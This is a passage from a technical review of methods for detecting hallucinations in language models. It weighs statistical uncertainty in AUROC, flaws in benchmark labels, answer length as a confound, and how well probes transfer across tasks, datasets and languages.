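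With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is 0.049. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85, so the metric could be fairly weak or good. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 on either side would take about 1,130 answers of each kind. Adding answers of only one kind helps much less. With 50 hallucinated answers and 5,000 correct ones, the interval would still run from about 0.67 to 0.83.

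The tests in the quantized-model study had about 40 answers of each kind. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.914, the formula gives an interval of about 0.85 to 0.98. That is narrow enough to show that the probe is better than attention entropy on TruthfulQA, where the gap is more than 0.3, but not that probes work better on Qwen than on Mistral, where the AUROCs differ by only 0.011.

For Yeats and colleagues' 400 multiplication questions, the interval around 0.92 is about 0.90 to 0.94. The contrast between multiplication and counting and the reversal on incoherent responses are both much too large to be due to sampling error. The formula probably overstates the uncertainty here, because it assumes that all the answers are independent. Each incorrect response in this experiment is paired with a correct response to the same question, and the two tend to score high or low together.

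The 0.92 is a precise estimate only for questions from the same template. Testing a thousand more multiplication questions would make it more precise, but would not show how the metric performs on medical advice or news summaries.

### Picking the best of 32 layers

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can make a useless metric look informative. With 50 answers of each kind, the measured AUROC of a metric whose true AUROC is 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.058, so at any one layer it would exceed 0.6 only about 4% of the time. But if a researcher tried 32 independent layers, at least one would exceed 0.6 about 75% of the time.

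The average result for the best layer is also easy to calculate. The largest of 32 independent draws from a standard bell curve is about 2.07 on average, so the best AUROC would average

0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 ≈ 0.62

With ten layers instead of 32, it would be about 0.59. Some published results for fixed-formula metrics are in this range, including the hidden score's 0.58 on FAVA-Annotation. But that test had 167 passages of each kind, so the same calculation gives about 0.57.

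Real layers aren't independent. Each one adds to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring layers usually contain much of the same information and make similar errors. Trying 32 layers therefore causes less inflation than trying 32 independent metrics. If every layer gave the same scores, choosing between them would cause no inflation.

Researchers can measure the inflation by choosing the layer on one part of the data and testing it on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) did this with 12 layers, in a study of what hidden states reveal about the letters in words. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the average accuracy on each task by only 0.001 to 0.019. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) ran a similar check on probes for correct answers and found differences of 0.005 and −0.026 in AUROC, but this evidence is less direct because the check varied the number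 of dimensions the probe used, not the layer.

Large test sets help as well. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested its detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth responses and chose the layer using only the training data. Choosing one other setting, a mixing weight, on the test data raised the AUROC from 0.9236 to 0.9240. But the paper scored about 944 configurations on the same test responses, and this 0.0004 increase reflects only one of those choices. The total inflation could be larger.

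No standard choice of layer works for every model. In a 2026 talk, Yeats and colleagues presented probes that detect wrong values in tool calls, the instructions a model writes to operate other software. Among eight models with 8 billion parameters, the best layer ranged from 5 to 30 and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.91. The best layer was 10 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 for a model that another developer had built from Llama-3-8B. A user who switches models, even to a closely related one, would therefore need new labelled answers to choose the layer again.

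## Do the high scores survive stricter benchmarks?

An AUROC depends on the test's labels and answers as well as on the detector. If many labels are wrong, or if hallucinated answers differ from correct ones in length or style, a metric can score well without detecting false claims. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested detectors under stricter conditions. In two of them, most fixed-formula metrics did little better than guessing or counting words. Trained probes did better on some datasets, but two of the studies reached opposite conclusions about how well they work on RAGTruth.

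### Labels based on shared words

Every answer in a test must be labeled as correct or hallucinated, and checking thousands by hand takes a lot of work. Many researchers therefore use ROUGE-L, a formula developed for evaluating automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the answer gives precision, dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall, and the score is the F1 of the two. A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

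*The Illusion of Progress*, published in August 2025, gives examples of how this goes wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference answer is "1813". One of the reply's 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 0.15. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. In another example, the model answers "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5 and the rule accepts the wrong answer.

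When the reference is a single word, an answer of n words that contains it scores 2/(n + 1), so any correct answer of six or more words falls below 0.3. The label then depends heavily on length, and any metric that correlates with length will look like a good hallucination detector.

To measure the effect, *The Illusion of Progress* had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets and labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with a judge. The judge was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer's meaning with the reference. On NQ-Open, a set of 3,610 real Google queries, ROUGE-L counted 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct and the judge counted 39.0%. These are the AUROCs for the same answers under both sets of labels:

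| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Hidden score | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Effective rank is the exponential of matrix entropy, so both put answers in the same order. Perplexity comes from the average token probability. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. With ROUGE-L labels, answer length scores highest in the table.

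*The Illusion of Progress* reports drops of 30.4% for EigenScore and 45.9% for perplexity, but it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original scores, the drops are 23% and 31%.

The drops also varied a lot. With Llama on the same questions, EigenScore's score fell from 0.816 to 0.686, while perplexity's hardly changed (0.709 to 0.700). With Llama on TriviaQA, the scores for perplexity and semantic entropy rose, from 0.733 to 0.789 and from 0.769 to 0.832, because labels based on shared words had made both metrics look worse than they were.

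More elaborate formulas don't solve the problem. BERTScore, which compares vectors representing the words' meanings instead of the words themselves, was worse than ROUGE-L at separating the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected. Its AUROCs were 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE-L.

### Answer length on its own

Even with the judge's labels, length remained a surprisingly strong competitor. These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets:

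| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.686 | 0.656 |
| Average length of the repeated answers | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Length of one answer | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| Effective rank | 0.638 | 0.611 |
| Hidden score | 0.520 | 0.544 |

EigenScore needs ten answers and their hidden states. The average length of the ten answers detected hallucinations almost as well, and the length of a single answer did better than both measures of scatter within an answer. Semantic entropy, which is computed from the model's outputs, had a clearer advantage over length.

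EigenScore also correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This could mean that EigenScore measures only length, or that a model that is unsure writes answers that are both longer and more varied. Comparing answers of similar length would help separate the two explanations, but *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't do this.

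Showing the models five examples of short answers made their answers more uniform and helped some metrics. The hidden score rose to 0.648 for Llama and 0.641 for Mistral, but the length of a single answer still did better, at 0.671 and 0.693. EigenScore beat average length for Llama (0.746 to 0.721) but not for Mistral (0.694 to 0.713).

The judge in this second test labelled refusals to answer as hallucinations, even though a refusal is not a false claim. Llama refused 692 of the NQ-Open questions after seeing the examples, and these refusals make up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinated. Refusals were much rarer without the examples (72 for Mistral on NQ-Open), so they have little effect on the comparison with ROUGE-L.

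### The judge makes mistakes too

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. But the sample deliberately favoured answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so these percentages don't show how accurate either is on ordinary answers.

Mistakes in the labels can push an AUROC in either direction. If they have nothing to do with the detector's scores, they pull it towards 0.5:

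measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 20% of "hallucinated" labels and 5% of "correct" labels are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.725. EigenScore's 0.669 may therefore slightly understate its accuracy. ROUGE-L's labeling errors, by contrast, depend on length, so they raise the score of any detector that also depends on length.

A language model acting as judge can likewise favour detectors that resemble it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, which contains 3,224 answers based on supplied documents, each labelled by several people. The judge matched the human labels 74.9% of the time. A detector that used a prompted language model had an F1 score of 0.692 against the human labels but 0.929 against the judge's. When the researchers instead flipped 15% of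 the human labels at random, the same detector's F1 fell to 0.613. Internal metrics resemble a prompted judge less closely, so they probably benefit less from its mistakes.

### Text that gives the answer away

Even with better labels, a benchmark can give misleading scores if its answers contain clues to which ones are hallucinated. *HaluEval* (2023) took the correct answers to its questions from an existing dataset and instructed ChatGPT to write the hallucinated ones. A detector could learn to tell them apart by ChatGPT's style, without checking any facts.

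Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B to classify answers from their text. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval's questions, but 0.671 on RAGTruth's and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Models made the errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ without being told to. Part of the gap comes from base rates, since flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval and only about 0.30 on RAGTruth's questions. But the classifier's accuracy was also lower on RAGTruth, at 87.4% compared with 99.6% on HaluEval, and a detector that never flagged anything would be right on about 82% of the RAGTruth answers.

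As a control for internal metrics, *PARALLAX* (May 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six datasets with TxTemb, a baseline that scores answers by text similarity without using hidden states. It treats a method's high score as suspect unless the method beats TxTemb's AUROC by at least 0.05. No method could do that on HaluEval, because TxTemb reached 0.98 and the maximum AUROC is 1.

The problem comes from teacher forcing, in which the model reads a supplied answer instead of generating its own. Its hidden states then reflect the wording of that answer, including any sign of who wrote it, and a probe can use those signs just as TxTemb does. *PARALLAX* tested this with its own trained probe, DRIFT, which reads hidden states at four layers and the changes between them. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 when the model generated its own answers to the same questions.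 Lee and colleagues had found a similar drop on TruthfulQA when they applied a direction derived from supplied answers to generated ones.

A method that beats a text-similarity score by 0.05 may not have found a sign of falsehood in the hidden states. A more capable text classifier might close the gap, as the near-perfect classifier on HaluEval suggests. This control is therefore more useful for showing that evidence is weak than for confirming it.

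### Twenty-two methods on one model

*PARALLAX* ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in most earlier tests. The following table gives a selection of the AUROCs:

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (TxTemb) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
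| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HalluShift | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The version of SAPLMA in this test uses a linear probe on the last token's hidden state instead of the original's small neural network. HaloScope and MIND, which learn from hidden states without human labels, were close to chance on most datasets, as were EigenScore and average token probability.

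The two supervised probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT, stand out on HaluBench, where both scored 0.91 and beat text similarity by 0.14. Across 12 open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, each probe averaged 0.88 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA averaged 0.71 and DRIFT averaged 0.67, about the same as text similarity. A version of DRIFT without the changes between layers did at least as well on both datasets, so adding those changes to the hidden states did not improve detection.

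The 0.91 needs some qualification, because *PARALLAX* treats HaluBench as a set of freely generated answers. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HaluBench, lists six sources for it. For four of them, GPT-4o turned correct reference answers into hallucinations by making small changes. The fifth, HaluEval's question-answering set, supplies 10,000 of the roughly 15,000 items. Only the 900 answers from the sixth, RAGTruth, contain errors that models made spontaneously. The labels seem reliable, since people agreed with 94% of them in a check of 200 altered and original answers. But most of the hallucinated answers again come from a model instructed to produce them, so the probes may have learned some patterns in that model's writing.

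### Problems in the *PARALLAX* results

Several figures in *PARALLAX* conflict with its text or with each other. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but the table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM, another probe. If the 0.78 is correct, a simple measure of how much the hidden states vary was by far the best method on the hardest dataset. The same measure scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, so anyone using it would have to reverse its direction between the two datasets.

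DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu, a medical dataset, in the main table, but 0.89 in a table meant to verify the high scores. Four methods with very different designs all score 0.67 on HaluBench, but the text gives a range of 0.49 to 0.62 for three of them.

The near-chance results for EigenScore may also have a technical cause. *PARALLAX* reports a temperature of zero for all generation, which makes a model choose the most probable token at every step. Ten answers to the same question would then be identical, and EigenScore would have no differences to measure. But the paper also mentions ten random samples, so it is unclear whether the EigenScore tests used this setting. In *The Illusion of Progress*, where the ten answers did vary, EigenScore averaged 0.66 to 0.69.

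SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is just as hard to explain. The text of HaluEval's answers almost reveals the label, so a probe applied to them should do well. In the study of quantized models, linear probes on supplied HaluEval answers scored at least 0.997. The probe in *PARALLAX* may have been applied to a different part of the text.

*PARALLAX* also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the others. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had an AUROC below 0.60. The two exceptions came from training on HaluEval, which gave 0.602 on TruthfulQA and 0.725 on HaluBench. The HaluBench result is a weak test of transfer because HaluBench contains HaluEval's questions.

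This table is difficult to interpret and can't show much about transfer, because DRIFT did much worse in it than in the main results even when the training and test data came from the same dataset. It scored 0.640 instead of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.595 instead of 0.73 on TruthfulQA, and 0.804 instead of 0.91 on HaluBench.

The text-only score of 0.98 on HaluEval is the best-supported result, since Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues independently trained a text classifier that was also near-perfect. The claim that most metrics carry no signal is weaker, because it depends on all 22 implementations working properly.

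### Two opposite results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth should be a fairer test than HaluEval because its errors occurred naturally. To build it, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 prompts to six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, and collected 17,790 answers. Each prompt asked the model to answer an everyday question, describe a restaurant or other business from a structured record, or summarise a news article. Two people labelled each answer independently.

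*PARALLAX* found that its supervised probes were no better than guessing on this dataset, with AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.47. In October 2026, *Grounding Probes* reported 0.879 to 0.894 for a linear probe.

Like the probe of O'Neill and colleagues, the Grounding Probe uses the hidden states of an observer model that reads the finished answer with its source. It works as follows:

1. It takes the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle of the observer and averages them.
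2. It rescales each number in the average to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training set.
3. It keeps the 512 directions in which the training answers vary most.
4. It applies logistic regression to those 512 values.

Steps 2 to 4 combine into one weighted sum of the averaged hidden state, so the result is still a single number along a single direction. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 answers and tested it on the other 2,700. The AUROC was 0.879 with the smallest observer, Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.894 with the largest, Qwen2.5-14B.

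The gap of more than 0.4 is far too large to come from chance, but the studies differ in many ways:

| Difference | *PARALLAX* | Grounding Probe | Measured effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training answers | About 400 | 15,090 | Not tested at 400 |
| Hidden states | Last token (SAPLMA) | Average over the answer | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Control of overfitting | Default penalty | Default penalty and 512 directions | 0.03 to 0.10 |
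| Numeric precision | 4-bit | 16-bit | Not tested for this case |
| Different base rates in one test | Unclear | Six models and three tasks pooled | About 0.04 |

*Grounding Probes* compared averaging the hidden states of all answer tokens with using only the second-last token's hidden state, on 5,000 of the training answers. At the best layer for each, averaging scored 0.733 to 0.803 and the single token scored 0.632 to 0.703. Averaging helped a good deal, but the single token still scored well above chance.

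**Overfitting.** Without step 3, the probe almost memorised its training set. With Qwen2.5-14B, its AUROC was 0.9995 on the training answers and 0.801 on the test answers. Keeping 512 directions raised the test score to 0.894. A stronger L2 penalty worked just as well, so having some regularisation matters more than the number of directions. *PARALLAX* used the same default penalty as the overfitted probe and had far fewer training answers, so it may have overfitted too. But even the overfitted probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.786 to 0.851.

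**Training size.** With only 400 answers, overfitting could be much worse, and *PARALLAX* found that results on RAGTruth were unstable even with its full training set. But a small training set isn't always a problem. On HaluBench, scores leveled off with 20 training answers, and on TruthfulQA 250 were nearly enough. Training the Grounding Probe on 400 answers would be a direct test, but the smallest set its developers tried had about 5,000.

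**Numeric precision.** During development, the Grounding Probe's score fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when its developers accidentally trained it on hidden states at one numeric precision and used it at another. Such a mismatch doesn't explain the result in *PARALLAX*, which used hidden states from 4-bit models for both training and testing. And the study of quantized models got good results from 4-bit hidden states on other datasets.

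Pooling groups with different base rates can raise an AUROC, as in the earlier history and chemistry example. When the developers calculated the AUROC separately for each of the six models, the average was 0.857, down from the pooled 0.894.

Even if we assume that the largest measured effects of averaging, overfitting control and base rates are additive, they lower 0.894 only to about 0.63, so they don't account for a score of 0.47.

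### Did the probes read the answers?

The RAGTruth scores in *PARALLAX* may be low because its probes were not reading the labelled answers, though neither study tests this directly. The paper attributes the low scores to a setting where "no answer text is present to exploit". If the probes read only the prompt, low scores are to be expected, because each RAGTruth prompt has six answers, often with different labels, and the prompt alone can't show which of them are wrong. When *Grounding Probes* read the hidden state just before the answer, the AUROC was only 0.522 to 0.524.

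The labels may also not have matched the answers. *PARALLAX* describes RAGTruth as a test on freshly generated answers, but Llama-3.3-70B is not among the six models whose answers people labelled. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers, the existing labels would not apply to them, and even a perfect detector would score badly.

The 0.47 is even stranger given how much hallucination rates differ between tasks. In RAGTruth's test set, the rates for the three tasks are about 64%, 23% and 18%. A score based only on the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73, and it should be easy to tell a restaurant record from a news article using a model's hidden states. A probe trained on a mixture of all three tasks should therefore beat chance just by identifying the task. It could fail to do so if the sample came mostly from one task, or if the hidden states were paired with the wrong labels. The 0.52 that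 *Grounding Probes* found before the answer is puzzling for the same reason, unless its 5,000 answers came mostly from one task.

An earlier result also supports the higher scores. *Grounding Probes* quotes an AUROC of 0.803 for SAPLMA from another team's test on RAGTruth answers by Llama models. Together, these results suggest that trained probes can detect unsupported answers in RAGTruth, and that the near-chance scores in *PARALLAX* come from something in its setup. Running both probes on the same hidden states and labels would show whether this is correct.

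### How much of the 0.89 is hallucination detection?

The score of 0.894 overstates how well the Grounding Probe ranks answers from one source. The probe's score averaged 0.859 over the three tasks and about the same over the six models. Neither average holds both task and model constant, because each task included answers from models with very different hallucination rates, and each model's answers covered all three tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) similarly warns that features of the RAGTruth tasks may correlate with the labels.

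Answer length explains less of the probe's performance than of EigenScore's. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. When the developers compared only answers of similar length, the probe's score fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

The comparison with text-based detectors is closer. LettuceDetect, a language model trained to mark unsupported passages, learned from the same RAGTruth labels and reached 0.864. The probe scored 0.030 higher, a small difference but larger than the sampling error. Training a detector on the text can therefore achieve most of the probe's score. The probe also uses hidden states from a separate model that reads the answer, not the model that wrote it, so the result doesn't show that a model's own internal activity reveals its errors.

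The probe outperformed asking the observer directly. When the researchers asked each observer whether any part of the answer lacked support and used the probability of "Yes" as a score, the AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. They tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap.

The probe also learned from some questionable labels. Niu and colleagues report that the two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers, and that a third review was added where they differed considerably. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) later compared the labels with a refined version and found 1,546 differences. In 676 of these cases, the original annotators had marked no hallucinations, but the refined version had at least one marked. Many of the additions were small numerical errors or claims slightly broader than the source.

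Other labels follow conventions that a user may not share. RAGTruth counts a statement as a hallucination if it is true but unsupported, or if it treats an empty field in a business record as a "no". A probe trained and tested on these labels can score well partly by learning these conventions. It has probably learned something more general too, because without further training it scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, though only 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries.

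The Grounding Probe is weakest when hallucinations are rare. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated in 9.3% and 10.2% of their answers. The probe ranked these answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.824, but its F1 was only about 0.40 at its standard threshold of 0.5. GPT-4 gave 42 hallucinated answers out of 450, so an F1 of 0.40 could mean that the probe caught 25 of them and raised 58 false alarms, in which case more than two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

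The threshold suited the full test set much better, where 34.9% of answers contained hallucinations and the F1 was 0.763. A user with a different hallucination rate would need labelled answers from their own setting to choose a new threshold. Changing the threshold wouldn't improve the probe's ranking of answers, which was least accurate on the two models that hallucinated least.

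## Does a metric tuned on one task work on another?

A domain shift is a change in subject, task or data between setting up a detector and using it. After such a shift, a detector may no longer rank hallucinated answers above correct ones. Or it may rank them as well as before but score every answer higher or lower, so the old threshold flags too many answers or too few. Choosing a new threshold can fix only the second problem.

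Some probes rank answers no better than chance on new data, while others keep an AUROC above 0.9. Much of the difference depends on how similar the new task is to the one they were tuned on.

### Near-chance results on RAGTruth and SQuAD

The most pessimistic results come from *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, which researchers at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw published in September 2025. They trained detectors on one of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested them on all three. These are the AUROCs for a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's hidden states:

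| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on business descriptions | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Business descriptions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

No probe scored above 0.56 on a task it hadn't been trained on. But the probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the tasks they were trained on (0.64 to 0.69 in another of the paper's tables), so their accuracy couldn't drop much.

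The drop was larger between datasets. A probe trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.69 on SQuAD and 0.45 on RAGTruth. Part of the 0.80 probably came from recognising the task, because business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than RAGTruth's other two tasks. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else scored 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70. That rule can't detect hallucinations on SQuAD, which has no business descriptions.

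Formulas that need no training can have the same problem if someone has to choose their settings. ReDeEP combines the model's attention to the source document with a measure of how much each layer's feed-forward network changes the model's predictions. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

The linear probe's figures may exaggerate how much its ranking suffered. In nearly every row of the paper's transfer tables, the probe's AUROC equals its recall after rounding. This would happen if the researchers calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, and averaged recall over hallucinated and correct answers. A detector that flagged every answer would then get an AUROC of 0.5, even if it ranked the answers well. That seems to have happened to a detector based on a sparse autoencoder (a network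 that re-expresses hidden states as more interpretable features), which scored exactly 0.5000 in the tests where it flagged every answer.

SAPLMA's AUROCs seem to be computed from its scores rather than its yes-or-no labels. After training on questions, it flagged every business description, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 if only the labels were used, but its AUROC was 0.59. Its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.65 on new tasks, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 on its own tasks, and was 0.55 when it was moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD. The paper therefore shows that these detectors are of little use on a new task with their old thresholds. It is weaker evidence that a detector that ranks responses well on one task will rank them poorly on another, because SAPLMA didn't rank them well within any single task.

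### Better results between similar question sets

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, tested a detector that looks at how hidden states change instead of at the hidden states themselves. For each token at each layer, they calculate a score as follows:

1. They take the change that the layer makes to the token's hidden state.
2. They measure how far this change points along the hidden state of each token in the context, and convert the results into shares that add up to 1.
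3. They compare these shares with the token's attention weights, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

If a token divides its attention 90 to 10 between two tokens, but the change resembles both equally, the score is about 0.15. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the change, and a high score as a sign that the layer's second component did, by adding knowledge stored in the model. They average the score over all tokens to get one number per layer. On HaluEval, the number from layer 11 alone reached an AUROC of 0.77. The full detector uses a small neural network to combine the numbers from all layers.

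Zhang and colleagues trained the network on each of four datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA) and tested it on the other three. Its AUROC never fell below 0.66, and the average drop from familiar to unfamiliar data was 8.6%. SAPLMA's average drop was only slightly larger, at 10.2%. This suggests that the near-chance results on RAGTruth are due more to the change of task than to the detectors. All four datasets consist of questions with short answers, whereas a probe trained on RAGTruth's news summaries may be tested on its restaurant descriptions.

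Even with a score of 0.66, a probe moved to new data may do no better than length-normalised entropy, a simpler output-side signal that uses token probabilities and requires no labelled answers. That signal scored between 0.59 and 0.75 in the paper's main tests.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported higher figures. Its detector is a small transformer, with 4 to 30 million parameters, that reads the hidden states of all tokens at one middle layer. It can read the question and answer together, or only the question, to predict an error before the model answers. This method is different from the trained probe of the same name in *PARALLAX*, which did little better than chance on most new datasets.

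The detector was trained on each of four question sets and tested on the others, using layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B throughout because choosing a new layer for each test would have required labels from the new dataset. Most AUROCs on new datasets were between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. Semantic entropy scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the same four datasets, but it requires generating several answers. The detector's lower scores on new datasets were about as good as semantic entropy's, and its higher scores were clearly better.

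These datasets are also fairly similar. Three contain factual questions with short answers, and the fourth, MMLU-Pro, contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In all four, the model has to answer from memory. A detector could do well on all of them by recognising when the model is unfamiliar with a subject, but that would be much less useful for checking a summary against its source. Bhatnagar and colleagues didn't test summaries, conversations or code.

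### Similar skills and varied training data

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had found this pattern earlier, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained linear probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using ten datasets that covered factual questions, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. The probes read the hidden state at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, reading the hidden state there instead of at the last token raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

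Most of the probes beat chance on new datasets, but they rarely beat the output-based signal Orgad and colleagues compared them with, which was the lowest token score in the answer. The exceptions were mainly between datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred fairly well between sets of factual questions and between sets of common-sense problems. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. Lee and colleagues later found nearly orthogonal directions for different datasets, which fits this conclusion.

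Orgad and colleagues made two choices that favored the probes. They used the layer and token that worked best on the dataset they were testing, which a user without labels couldn't do. They also reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked most answers the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.3, would appear as 0.7. Because no score could fall below 0.5, even a useless probe would usually seem slightly better than chance.

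The probes in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) failed to transfer between tasks. The paper suggests that training on many datasets might help a probe learn something more general than one dataset's quirks, but acknowledges that a consistent signal might not exist.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried it on a large scale. They first trained a linear probe only on TruthfulQA. It was right 82% of the time there but 54% of the time on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds of task that the probe hadn't seen:

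| Method | Accuracy on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 61% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 65% |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 69% |
| Linear probe (difference between averages) | 70% |

All four figures are for Llama-2-7B. With Mistral-7B, the difference-between-averages method reached 77% accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. Someone with a fixed budget for labels would therefore do better to spread them over many tasks than to label thousands of answers from one.

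The probe's 70% accuracy may reflect how GPT-4-turbo writes false answers rather than a universal direction of truth. Liu and colleagues used supplied answers, and GPT-4-turbo wrote false ones for many of the datasets, including TriviaQA, one of the test sets. Training on varied subjects would not prevent the probe from learning that style. The 54% accuracy after training only on TruthfulQA could partly reflect a shift in the probe's scores between datasets, because its threshold was fixed.

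Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained their detector on all four of their datasets at once, and it did well on each. This shows that one detector can work on several tasks if it is trained on all of them. Whether varied training helps with a new task remains untested here, because every test set came from a dataset used in training.

### From one language to another

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, changed the language but kept the questions the same. They translated 772 TruthfulQA questions into Arabic and had six models answer in both languages. Their detector uses the same inputs as HalluShift, including the statistics on token probabilities. They trained it on one language and tested it on both:

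| Model | English to English | Arabic to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

With Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on English worked as well on Arabic as the one trained on Arabic, but with SILMA-9B it did slightly worse than chance. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models built mainly for Arabic, such as ALLaM and SILMA, represent the two languages less similarly than broadly multilingual models do. The results fit this explanation, but the study covers only two such models. A user could not have predicted from the English scores which detectors would work on Arabic, since five of the six were between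 0.67 and 0.72.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in five languages on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On one set of questions, about the capitals of countries, counties and other places, probes trained and tested on English had an average AUROC of about 0.80. The same probes scored roughly 0.62 in German, 0.56 in Bengali, 0.54 in Hindi and 0.52 in Urdu.

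Most of that loss came from changing the language rather than from a weaker signal in the other four languages. Separate probes for each of those four, trained and tested in the same language, scored between 0.70 and 0.74. A single probe trained on all five languages scored almost as well in the same four, between 0.67 and 0.72. As with Bhatnagar and colleagues' combined training, the training data included all the test languages, so it isn't known how the probe would do in a sixth.

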